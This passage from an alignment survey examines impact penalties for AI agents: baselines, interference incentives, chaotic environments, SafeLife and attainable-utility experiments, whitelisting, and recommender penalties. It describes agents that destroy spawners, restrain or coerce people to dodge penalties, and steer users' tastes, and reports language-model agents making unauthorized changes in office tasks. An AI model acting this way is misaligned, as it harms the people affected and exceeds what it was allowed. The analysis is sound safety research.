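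$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[R(s';g)\right] - d_{RR}(s;s')$$

The first term measures how much an agent could still do from the baseline state. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the real agent can't influence that state, so the term has no effect on which policy is best at a given time. With the stepwise baseline, $s'$ is the result of a noop from the agent's previous state, which the agent reached through its own actions. The agent can therefore increase its reward by making future baselines better.

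In the sushi example, if the agent has pushed the dish off the belt, a noop leaves it there. The baseline at later steps therefore has the dish beside the belt, and three of the four states are reachable. If the agent lets the human eat, the baseline has an eaten dish, and only one state is reachable. Relative reachability is zero in both cases, but the first term is $3/4$ after interference and $1/4$ after the meal. If the episode never ends and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gains a total of almost $0.5\beta$ by pushing the dish off the belt, ignoring the small effect of discounting on reachability.

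The incentive to interfere depends on whether the interference lasts. If the agent can only hold the dish back for one step at a time, a noop at any step would let the human eat it. The dish is then always eaten in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by holding it back. The agent does gain if a single action permanently prevents the human from eating the dish.

Relative reachability used as a plain penalty does not have this problem because it lacks the extra term. The interference comes from combining the future-task reward with the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues did not do in their experiments.

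### Recent uses

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong and colleagues adopted it in 2025 because it avoids repeated penalties and never penalizes doing nothing. Their penalty compares each action with a single noop, without rollouts. In their gridworlds, a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it and the other person does not move, so the experiments don't test delayed effects or interference.

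When inaction carries no penalty, an agent can fail to help someone. In a gridworld tested by Tong and colleagues, a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest route. Without a side-effect penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. With the penalty alone, it freed the person in 0.3%. The person would have stayed trapped by default, so leaving them there added no penalty, while breaking the vat did. Adding a separate reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

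*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison for software agents. It classes an action as having side effects if the action, compared with a noop, changes what is likely to happen at the next step to something such as a database, a financial ledger or a production system. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change freely and immediately, within limits set by contract.

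On its own, this definition misses delayed side effects, just as the one-step penalty does. If an agent schedules a database to be deleted at midnight and can cancel the job without losing anything, scheduling it does not count as a side effect. The deletion does not count either, because at midnight it goes ahead even if the agent does nothing.

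## Random and chaotic surroundings

An agent stands in a room with a vase, and its default is to stay where it is. A visitor walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over. Krakovna and colleagues use this example in their 2020 paper because their proof covers only deterministic worlds. The agent should let the visitor in even when the visitor will break the vase, and it should not break the vase itself when the visitor would leave it intact. A penalty that achieves both has to distinguish what the agent did from what happened by chance.

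### Effects and luck

The simplest baseline in a random world is an average over everything that might have happened by default. Suppose the deviation measure depends only on the vase, which counts as 1 if whole and 0 if broken. If the vase survives in 90% of default futures, its baseline value is 0.9.

Suppose a vase is worth 1 intact and 0 broken, and a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking it over if the agent does nothing. The baseline is the vase's expected value in that case, 0.9. If the visitor breaks the vase, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for something it didn't cause. Even if only losses count, an agent that stands still therefore expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it keeps the visitor out, the vase survives and the penalty is zero, so the agent gains by interfering even though the baseline is a world in which it did nothing.

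Drawing one default future at random gives the same expected penalties as averaging, because the imagined vase is still whole nine times in ten regardless of what happens to the real one. The last two columns of the table cover the case where the same random events occur in the baseline and the actual room, so that a visitor who trips in one also trips in the other.

| What the agent does | Average or random default, losses only | Average or random default, all differences | Same luck, losses only | Same luck, all differences |
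|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the visitor out | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Smashes the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A penalty that counts all differences can even reward destruction. If the visitor breaks the vase with probability $p$, the expected penalty, measured against the average outcome, is $2p(1-p)$ for standing still, $p$ for keeping the visitor out and $1-p$ for smashing the vase. The agent therefore does best to keep the visitor out when $p < 1/2$ and to smash the vase when $p > 1/2$. At $p = 0.9$, for example, the expected penalty is 0.18 for standing still and 0.10 for smashing the vase.

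The future-task reward has the same weakness. A task that needs the vase gives a reward only if the vase is whole in both the actual world and the reference world. If chance events in the two worlds are independent, this happens 81% of the time when the agent stands still and 90% of the time when it keeps the visitor out.

In a simulator, the designer can make the same chance events occur in both worlds. The simulator generates these events with a random number generator, which always produces the same results from the same starting number, or *seed*. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest refining their definition so that an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy is not optimal once the seed is fixed. Fixing the seed makes the world deterministic, so the proof applies again.

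This also handles actions that change a risk. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the visitor breaks the vase if it is below 0.10. If the agent moves the vase closer to the door, the threshold rises to 0.15. The two worlds then differ only when the number falls between 0.10 and 0.15, so the agent is penalized only for the extra breakages, which happen in 5% of cases. However, the designer has to give each event its own random numbers. If all events share one sequence and the agent turns the first visitor away, the number that would have determined whether that visitor broke the vase may be used for the second visitor instead.

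There is no random seed to fix outside a simulator, and Krakovna and colleagues saw no clear way to apply the idea in that setting. The agent can sometimes work out what would have happened. For example, if it was standing in a corner when the visitor tripped, the visitor would probably have tripped anyway. But if the agent keeps the visitor out, nobody can find out whether that visitor would have broken the vase.

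Another approach, used in Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, is to compare probabilities before anything happens. The vase has a 10% chance of breaking whether the agent is switched off or is on and standing still, so standing still brings no penalty. But an agent can keep a probability constant while changing who causes the event. Suppose it can recognize clumsy visitors, turns them away, and smashes the vase itself on one in nine of the remaining days. The vase still breaks on 10% of days, so a penalty that tracked only the vase would be zero, even though the agent has interfered with visitors and broken vases. Also tracking whether the visitor came in would detect this particular strategy.

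### Why chaos favours doing nothing

In the visitor example, most of the agent's actions have no influence on the vase, but in a chaotic system, almost any action eventually influences almost everything. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) discusses the usual illustration, in which a butterfly's wingbeat in Brazil leads to a tornado in Texas a week later.

The cause is the exponential growth of small differences. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of prediction, describes this growth as the mark of a chaotic system. If a small difference doubles every two days, a difference of one part in a million reaches full size after 20 doublings, or 40 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about 20 days. The weather may be even harder to predict, since according to Palmer there seems to be a fixed horizon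 beyond which prediction fails, however small the initial uncertainty.

When a robot crosses a room, it stirs the air, and some weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been if the robot had stood still. Everything an agent does or doesn't do has physical effects that compound over time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach.

Lindner and colleagues call the result an *inaction incentive*. It affects both inaction baselines, since a single action is enough to make later events differ from those that would follow a single noop. A designer may then find no penalty weight that both lets the agent act and prevents real damage.

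For example, a robot might earn 10 for a job if it breaks a vase on the way and 9 if it walks around the vase. Any movement changes the weather, which adds 100 to the deviation, and breaking the vase adds another 1. The robot prefers the careful route to the careless one only if $\beta$ is above 1. But it prefers the careful route to standing still only if $100\beta$ is less than 9, which requires $\beta$ to be below 0.09.

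How much this matters depends on which actions have chaotic consequences. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions have chaotic consequences, penalizing them heavily interferes little with the agent's ordinary work.

When a deviation measure has a maximum, chaos has the opposite effect. If every action already brings the largest possible penalty, the penalty no longer influences which action the agent chooses. Arbital calls this "chaotic permissiveness". In its example, the agent will move all the air in the atmosphere whatever it does, so it may as well move the air to where that is useful. The entry also warns that the problem could stay hidden during training. An agent with a crude model of the world would see few consequences of its actions and behave cautiously,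 then lose that caution when, with a better model, it saw that all its actions had enormous consequences.

Daniel Filan turned two of Arbital's examples into test cases in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*. In the first, Chaotic Weather, a system has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start a new ice age, which would be more efficient. Any action disturbs the positions and speeds of nearly all the air molecules on Earth, and the ice age disturbs them no more than ordinary cooling does. A penalty based on individual molecules is therefore no higher for the ice age than for ordinary cooling. If it is high enough to prevent the ice age, it also prevents ordinary cooling, and the system does nothing.

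Chaos could also bring back the incentive to interfere. Arbital describes an AI that has to paint cars and will get further tasks later. Its actions today will disturb the weather in any case, but it could use the first task to set up a system that controls the weather. Its later actions would then no longer have chaotic effects, so they would be penalized less. Here the agent gains by stopping a natural process even though the baseline changes with the world. The example requires an AI with extraordinary abilities, and a penalty that covers each task separately would presumably apply to building the system. But the incentive remains if the later penalties the AI avoids add up to more than the penalty for building the system.

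### Coarse descriptions of the world

The proposed remedy is to describe the world less finely, which Armstrong and Levinstein call *coarse-graining*. The designer chooses a large number of variables and treats any two worlds as the same if all of these variables have the same values in both. Their examples include air pressures, share prices, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates.

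Without some grouping of this kind, the comparison of probabilities makes no sense. An exact world either contains a running AI or it doesn't, so it has probability zero under one of the two conditions. With grouping, the agent can compare the probability that the air pressure in Dhaka next month falls in a given range if the AI is on with the probability if it is off. Since nobody can predict how the robot's movements will affect the pressure, the two probabilities are the same and the penalty is zero, even though the actual pressure will differ from what it would have been.

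This answer depends on both the coarse variable and the agent's ignorance. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited ability to predict helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. Lindner and colleagues point out, however, that the inaction incentive grows as agents become better at prediction. Making an agent worse at prediction isn't attractive, because it needs to foresee side effects to avoid them. But if *The Power of Intelligence* is right that no degree of intelligence overcomes exponentially growing uncertainty, chaos would keep even a very capable agent from knowing its effect on the weather a few months ahead.

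Arbital raises the question of whether an agent penalized only for foreseeable effects could release poison without penalty as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Comparing probabilities would detect this harm if the variables included the total number of people poisoned. It would miss the harm if the variables recorded only what happened to particular people, because each person's risk would be slight.

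Lindner and colleagues raise two objections to coarse descriptions. The first is that the world remains just as sensitive to small changes, which may affect the coarse variables too. For example, the robot's movements can change whether it rains on a particular day, which is a coarse fact. This objection is strong against a penalty that compares the actual weather with one exact alternative history, but it seems weaker against one that compares probabilities, because the robot's movements barely change the chance of rain in two months.

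Their second objection is that a more advanced AI may do better if it can change its own description of the world, but the designer would then lose control over how coarse that description is. The designer could keep a separate, fixed description for the penalty alone. The agent could then change anything that description omits without penalty, and what it learned about the world would not help fill the gaps.

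Armstrong and Levinstein's formula for using these variables has a further problem. It measures only the largest change in the probability of any one *combination* of values. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each with two equally likely values, so that every combination has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the AI seizes control of 50 of the variables and fixes their values, the most likely combinations still have a probability of only $2^{-50}$, so the penalty before weighting is less than one in a quadrillion. Adding variables makes this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid the problem, because for each of the 50, the probability of either value would change by 0.5.

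Choosing the variables also requires some knowledge of what people care about. In Filan's second case, Chaotic Hurricanes, any action causes some hurricanes and prevents others, while the total stays roughly the same. The system can cool the data centre normally, in which case the new hurricanes hit empty land, or it can steer hurricanes into industrial countries so that those countries emit less greenhouse gas. A description that records only the number of hurricanes treats these two options as equal. To distinguish them, it has to record where the hurricanes strike and what is there.

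People can disagree about which effects should count, even when they know all the facts. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, since many small things could have swung such an election.

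In Filan's version, the voter, Charlie, would by default eat apricots for breakfast and elect Alice, but would prefer biscuits and would then elect Bob. Impact penalties typically lead the system to serve apricots to preserve the default election result. Armstrong and Levinstein's view implies that it should serve biscuits. Filan is less sure, because a system free to decide many close calls could push important features of the world in one direction. That worry seems justified if the system knows how Charlie will vote. If it doesn't know, Alice and Bob have the same chances with either breakfast, so a penalty that compares probabilities would let the system serve biscuits.

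### SafeLife

The most informative experiments on random surroundings use SafeLife, a simulated world that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced in *SafeLife 1.0*. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and every square changes at once according to three rules:

- A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life.
- A living square with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
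- Every other square stays as it is.

The eight surrounding squares count as neighbours. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate, travel across the grid, or grow chaotically.

SafeLife adds an agent that can walk and can create or remove life on adjacent squares. No square next to the agent comes to life or dies, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. In creation tasks, the agent earns three points for each living square it adds in marked blue areas. In removal tasks, it earns one point for each red square it clears. It earns one more point for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone.

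Some levels also contain *spawners*, which bring neighbouring squares to life at random. Their yellow patterns continually grow and collapse inside a fenced area. If the agent walks through a yellow pattern, the pattern soon grows back, whereas many green patterns never recover. A cautious agent that has to disturb something should therefore prefer to disturb yellow patterns, but it has no reason to get rid of them.

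To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley use an inaction baseline adapted to chance:

1. They run the level for as long as the episode lasted, but without the agent, and then record the next 1,000 states.
2. They take the level as the agent left it and record the next 1,000 states there too.
3. For each square, they work out how often it contains each kind of life in the two sets of states.
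4. They measure the difference with the *earth-mover distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other by moving life between squares.

Moving one unit of life over $k$ squares counts as $\tanh(k/5)$, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and approaches 1 for long distances. Creating or removing a unit counts as 1. If a yellow square is alive in 500 of the 1,000 states without the agent and in 480 of the 1,000 with it, that square contributes at most 0.02, even if the two runs never have the same pattern at the same time.

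The score thus compares how the patterns usually look and ignores their exact history, which is a form of coarse-graining. Even without an agent, two runs of the same spawner differ by about 10% of the average number of random living squares. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so 4,000 states would halve it.

The method depends on new random patterns continuing to appear, so that one long run passes through most of what could have happened. It would not solve the case of the visitor, because a broken vase stays broken in all 1,000 later states. However many states the designer recorded, there would still be an 18% chance that the vase was broken in one of two separate runs but not the other.

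### What the starting-state penalty did to the spawners

Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing, because it takes a lot of computation and an agent trained on it might learn to satisfy the test without becoming safer in general. In training, they used a simple starting-state penalty. The agent lost $\lambda$ whenever a square changed from its starting condition and got $\lambda$ back when the square returned to it. They expected this penalty to work badly where the surroundings change by themselves.

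If a spawner keeps an average of 20 squares alive that were empty at the start, the agent is $20\lambda$ worse off for as long as the spawner runs. It has an incentive to destroy the spawner and clear the area, because it would recover the $20\lambda$ and lose only $\lambda$ for the missing spawner.

The table gives the results for the levels with spawners. Each average covers 100 levels, and the agent played each level ten times. Damage scores are fractions of the greatest possible damage. Yellow patterns score about 0.1 from noise even if the agent touches nothing.

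| Task | Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of task completed | Steps taken (limit about 1,000) | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Creation | 0.5 | 0.39 | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Creation | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Creation | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
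| Removal | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the removal task, the agent without a penalty left the yellow patterns alone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it still completed most of the task but did almost as much damage to the yellow patterns as possible, while damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty gives the agent a reason to destroy newly generated patterns, because doing so brings the level closer to its starting condition. They add that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create anything.

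The time the agent spent in each level rose from 131 steps to 988, partly because clearing yellow patterns takes time. The agent probably also stayed longer because this avoided a penalty. In training, each exit took it to a new level, where spawners brought a large penalty soon after it arrived.

The effect was much weaker in the creation task, where yellow damage stayed at the noise level until $\lambda$ reached 1.5, by which point the agent was completing almost none of its task. This may be because an agent that has learned to remove red squares can already remove yellow ones. In the removal task, the agent changed almost nothing at $\lambda = 1.5$. Its incentive to clear the yellow patterns was stronger than at lower values of $\lambda$, but it had apparently failed to learn how to act on that incentive. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that the seemingly random penalties drowned out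 the reward.

In levels without spawners, the same penalty with $\lambda = 1$ reduced green damage from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task and from 0.27 to 0.19 in the removal task, while the share of the task completed fell by 0.06 in both. In a third kind of level, the agent only had to reach the exit, past oscillating green patterns and random yellow ones. It succeeded 64% of the time without a penalty but only 6.7% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, and green damage did not fall.

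Wainwright and Eckersley generated their levels automatically to test side effects in general, so their results show interference in levels that, unlike the Sushi gridworld, were not individually designed to elicit it. The results are preliminary because they seem to rest on one trained agent for each task and weight, and because strong interference at a useful level of performance appeared in only one of the two tasks.

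### Attainable utility among the spawners

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility in SafeLife. As in the earlier gridworlds, the penalty compares how well the agent could pursue each goal after its action with how well it could after a noop. Here the penalty is the average difference across goals, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. This form of the stepwise baseline suits random worlds because each value being compared is an average over the possible random outcomes.

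In the visitor example, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 if the vase survives the visit, and the agent can protect the vase only by keeping the visitor out now. The goal is worth 0.9 after a noop and 1 if the agent keeps the visitor out, so interfering brings a penalty of $0.1\lambda$. A noop brings no penalty in any state, however random the world, because its value is then compared with itself. An agent without a task therefore has no incentive to interfere, even if it has learned the values badly, since the same errors appear on both sides of the comparison. But an action that replaces one 10% risk to the vase with another leaves the average at 0.9 and also brings no penalty.

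SafeLife levels have billions of states, too many for the tables of values in the earlier gridworlds. Turner and colleagues let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only goal in the set. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, and the rest of its training on the task with the penalty. They compared it with an agent without a penalty and with one that had a starting-state penalty, on four tasks:

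| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to no penalty | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green patterns | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Creation, more green patterns | 63% | Fewer side effects than attainable utility, less reward |
| Removal | about 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Creation, with spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

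In the first three tasks, nothing changes by itself, and the agent with the starting-state penalty protected the green patterns well. It wandered erratically once spawners were present. The agent with the attainable utility penalty earned 111% as much reward as the agent without a penalty and took 67% as long. A penalty can't improve on the best possible policy for a task, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them. At higher penalty weights, which they tried only in the first task, the agent stopped moving.

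This is the best evidence so far that an impact penalty can work in random surroundings, but it doesn't test interference. The score counted only green patterns, so an agent that destroyed every spawner would have lost nothing for the missing yellow ones. The agents also faced levels they had trained on, eight at a time. The paper is inconsistent about a variant with a cruder random goal. It describes the variant as doing extremely poorly among the spawners, but also as matching the main version's reward with 48% fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty.

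*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's penalty signal to train a separate "safety agent" that can then help with different tasks, instead of subtracting the signal from the agent's reward. This may make the protection easier to reuse, but it doesn't change which events the signal counts as side effects.

### Tests on current agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether agents, including those built on language models, interfere with changes they did not cause. Recent benchmarks cover side effects or changing surroundings, but not both together.

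*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in office work. Eleven language models each carried out 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first.

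The benchmark lists the changes the user has authorized, plus a few bookkeeping changes, and counts every other change the agent makes, rather than comparing the result with a baseline state. Chance events could not affect this count because it covers only the agent's own actions. It would include an agent's unauthorized cancellation of a scheduled message. But someone has to write the list for every task, which is the work that impact penalties were meant to avoid. In these tasks nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the agents had no outside events to prevent.

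Other benchmarks do change the surroundings. *EnvOS* (2026) changes information an agent has already read, such as a clinic's location or an insurance limit, and tests whether the agent acts on the old value. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) changes the names and structure of an agent's tools between versions and checks whether the agent still finds the facts it needs. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 18 changing environments. The models averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before a change, 12.70 when it arrived, and 11.21 by the fourth task affected. All three papers measure how well agents adapt to a change, not whether they try to prevent or reverse it.

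A direct test could use a similar setup. Researchers could tell an agent to leave a server as it found it, then have a scheduled update arrive halfway through its task, with the agent permitted to block or undo the update. That instruction resembles a starting-state baseline put into words. The SafeLife results don't show whether a language model would take it literally, because those agents learned to interfere from a numerical penalty over millions of steps.

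## When the change comes from other people

In the Sushi gridworld, the human eats whatever reaches the end of the belt and never reacts to the agent. Real people make choices that an agent can influence. A designer who penalizes side effects therefore has to decide which of people's actions count as effects of the agent.

Alex Turner ran into this problem in 2018 while developing an impact penalty called *whitelisting*. Turner called an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops people from causing them. Clinginess is an interference incentive directed at people.

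### Whitelisting

Most penalties start from changes the agent should avoid. Whitelisting, which Turner described in *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, starts from a list of changes that are allowed and penalizes all others. It works in three steps:

1. The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates what each one is, for example 95% likely to be a vase and 5% likely to be a pile of shards.
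2. After each time step, it compares its new estimates with the previous ones.
3. It receives a penalty proportional to the probability that has moved from one class to another, unless the whitelist allows that transition.

If the estimate for the vase falls from 95% to 5%, the penalty is proportional to 0.9. The agent learns the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes, such as videos. The whitelist is directional, so it can allow someone to turn shards into a vase but not a vase into shards.

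Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to five by five squares, where the agent was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. Apparently nobody else was in these gridworlds, so the test could not reveal clinginess.

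The second step, the comparison, detects that a vase has become shards but not who broke it, so the agent receives the same penalty when a person drops the vase. Turner expected that a capable agent might avoid such penalties by putting objects into some kind of protective stasis before starting its task. Adding more transitions to the whitelist doesn't solve this. If the whitelist allows sushi to disappear, a person can eat it undisturbed, but the agent can also throw it away without penalty.

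Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, called this the method's most damning failure in a comment on the post. Demski argued that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI worse, and that whitelisting would do so by leading the AI to limit the impact of everything around it.

Krakovna suggested an inaction baseline, so that the agent would be penalized only for transitions that would not have happened by default. Turner replied that this accounts for what people would have done without the agent, but not for what they do in response to it. For example, an agent might cure sick people who would otherwise have died, and they might then occasionally break vases that would not have broken by default. Turner thought a clingy agent would probably cure the patients and then put them in stasis.

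### Three comparisons

Turner next tried to separate an agent's effects from a person's in a series of thought experiments. The person follows a policy $\pi_H$ and the agent follows $\pi_M$. Together they produce a set of immediate and delayed effects, written $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$.

In the simplest case, each of them acts once, at the same time. The agent pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

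where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and the minus sign removes every effect that also appears in the second set. This is the ordinary comparison with inaction. It works here because the person has no chance to react.

In the second case, which Turner called stationary, both act many times, but no action changes what either can do later. The person can now respond. Suppose the agent switches on a light and the person, seeing it, presses a button that floods the cellar. The ordinary comparison charges the agent for the flood. Turner's version lets the person in the comparison world act as if they had seen the agent carry out its plan, although the agent does nothing there:

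$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H \mid \pi_M, \varnothing)$$

The cellar then floods in both worlds, so the agent pays nothing for it.

The third case, called iterative, is closest to real life because one party's actions change what the other can do. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, where the person can reach it, and the person smashes it. In the second comparison, the agent never moved the vase, so the person tries to smash it but can't reach it. Because the vase survives in that comparison, the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

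In Turner's solution, the agent simulates the world with and without each action and notes which effects occur only if it acts. Both simulations run on into the future, as inaction rollouts do. Once the agent has pushed the vase, the moved vase is in both worlds at the next comparison, and the person smashes it in both. The agent avoids any penalty for the smashed vase only if the comparison for the push itself leaves out the person's response to it.

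An agent may push a vase off a table and catch it, but a simulation that stops the plan after the push would show a broken vase. To correct this error, Turner counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the agent completes its plan. The same correction would give the agent in the open-door example a reason to close the door.

The scheme needs an agent that can perfectly predict the world and the people in it, and a way to identify everyone whose choices matter. Even then, it creates a new problem.

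### Restraining people or working through them

If people's choices never count against the agent, it can avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage, for example by threatening or manipulating someone into breaking the vase. If people's choices do count, the agent gains by restricting what people can do. The table shows when the agent would receive a penalty under three kinds of comparison.

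| How the vase breaks | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Turner's iterative comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person breaks it and would have done so anyway | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| A person chooses to break it after the agent moves it within reach | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| The agent threatens a person into breaking it | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| The agent breaks it | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

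A designer would probably want different answers in the second and third rows, but every comparison gives the same answer for both, because in each case the agent does something and a person then breaks the vase. Turner doubted that anyone could distinguish coercion from ordinary influence without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and so regarded the trade-off as a property of impact penalties rather than a flaw in this scheme.

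Krakovna replied that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would not necessarily lead it to restrain them, because putting people in stasis is also a very large effect. The agent might instead avoid influencing people unnecessarily, which would be good. Turner answered that it was unclear how to measure "stopping humans from having effects" without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

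Turner considered penalizing the agent whenever the world changed differently from how it would have by default. Restraining people would then be penalized, but so would almost anything else, and the agent would try to make the world follow one particular history. Krakovna pointed out that the agent would still have an incentive to offset. If it deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, the default future contains no human activity, so everything people do afterwards departs from that future and is penalized.

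Krakovna's reply seems right about things people would have done anyway, as long as the measure detects that they didn't happen. Whitelisting might not, because locking a person in a room doesn't change any object's class. The reply is weaker for things people do because of the agent. The baseline doesn't include these, so preventing them brings the world closer to it. The designer then has to rely on the penalty for restraining people being larger than the penalty the agent avoids by doing so.

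Later work on causality offers finer measurements. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect on an outcome passes through a chosen set of other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates this part of the total effect from the part that passes through the state of the environment, then divides the first part among the individual agents. A designer could use such a measure to show that the damage to the vase came through the person. This would not settle who is responsible, because the damage would come through the person whether they chose freely or were threatened.

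### Tastes that change by themselves

An agent can also change what people want. A recommender system, which selects the videos or articles a user sees, can get more clicks over time by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A designer might therefore penalize the system whenever a user's tastes differ from what they were at the start.

This is a starting-state baseline applied to a person, and it has the same fault. Suppose a listener likes jazz but would, without any influence from the system, prefer folk from the fourth of ten steps onward. If the system is penalized $\lambda$ for each step at which the listener's taste differs from the original, letting the change happen leads to a total penalty of $7\lambda$. If a steady supply of jazz would prevent the change, the system can avoid the whole penalty by supplying it. If the baseline is instead the listener's natural development,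 the system receives no penalty for accepting the change and a penalty of $7\lambda$ for preventing it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) estimates this natural development of a user's tastes. Ideally, the estimate would be the path those tastes would take if the user could see and consider all the available content. Nobody has data on such users, so the paper substitutes the path that tastes would take under a recommender that chooses at random. The baseline is random selection because a recommender that shows nothing has no users.

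To estimate this path, they train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers each user's tastes and simulates how those tastes would change under a different recommender. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because the records don't include tastes.

The penalty compares how much different versions of the same user would like the items that the user actually chose. If $x_t$ describes the chosen item and $u_t$ the user's current tastes, the match between them is $x_t^\top u_t$. The system maximizes the total over time of

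$$x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{nat}}$$

where $u_0$ stands for the initial tastes, $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ for the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. Natural drift therefore supplements the initial tastes as a comparison and doesn't replace them. Carroll and colleagues recognize that a system judged only against initial tastes would try to keep users from changing, and describe the combination as a way of hedging their bets.

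They tested it on simulated users, whose true tastes they could observe. Each taste was a direction on a circle. Users' tastes started near 130°, but their choices were more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a system could earn more by moving them there. The table gives the average total over each simulated sequence of recommendations. A "short-sighted" system considers only the next choice, and a "long-term" one uses reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

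| System | Match with current tastes | Match with initial tastes | Match with natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty pushed users' tastes into one small region. It got the most engagement, but with items that the users would not have liked at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but also reduced engagement by about 30%.

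These results don't show whether the penalty leaves users free to change. All three terms had equal weight, and Carroll and colleagues report no run that used natural drift as the only comparison. With the penalty, the long-term system's recommendations suited the users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28) or those they would have developed naturally (4.57), so the system may still have favoured their earlier tastes.

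In that experiment, the system trained on the simulated users and had access to their true tastes. When it instead learned from the neural network's imitation of them, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The network's estimates of these sums were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but understated how badly the unpenalized one performed, which matters if a designer uses them to decide whether a system is safe to release.

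### Removing the reason to influence people

Farquhar and colleagues take a different approach, called *path-specific objectives*. The designer marks part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as *delicate*, which means that it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

Suppose the agent is considering action $a$, and $\bar{a}$ is a default action. The agent values $a$ by the total reward it would collect if it took $a$ while the delicate part, $Z$, developed as it would have done after $\bar{a}$:

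$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

For a recommender, $Z$ is the user's tastes. The system gets the same reward whether it changes those tastes, preserves them or leaves them alone, because the reward is always calculated from the default tastes. It therefore has no incentive to manipulate the user or to hold their tastes fixed.

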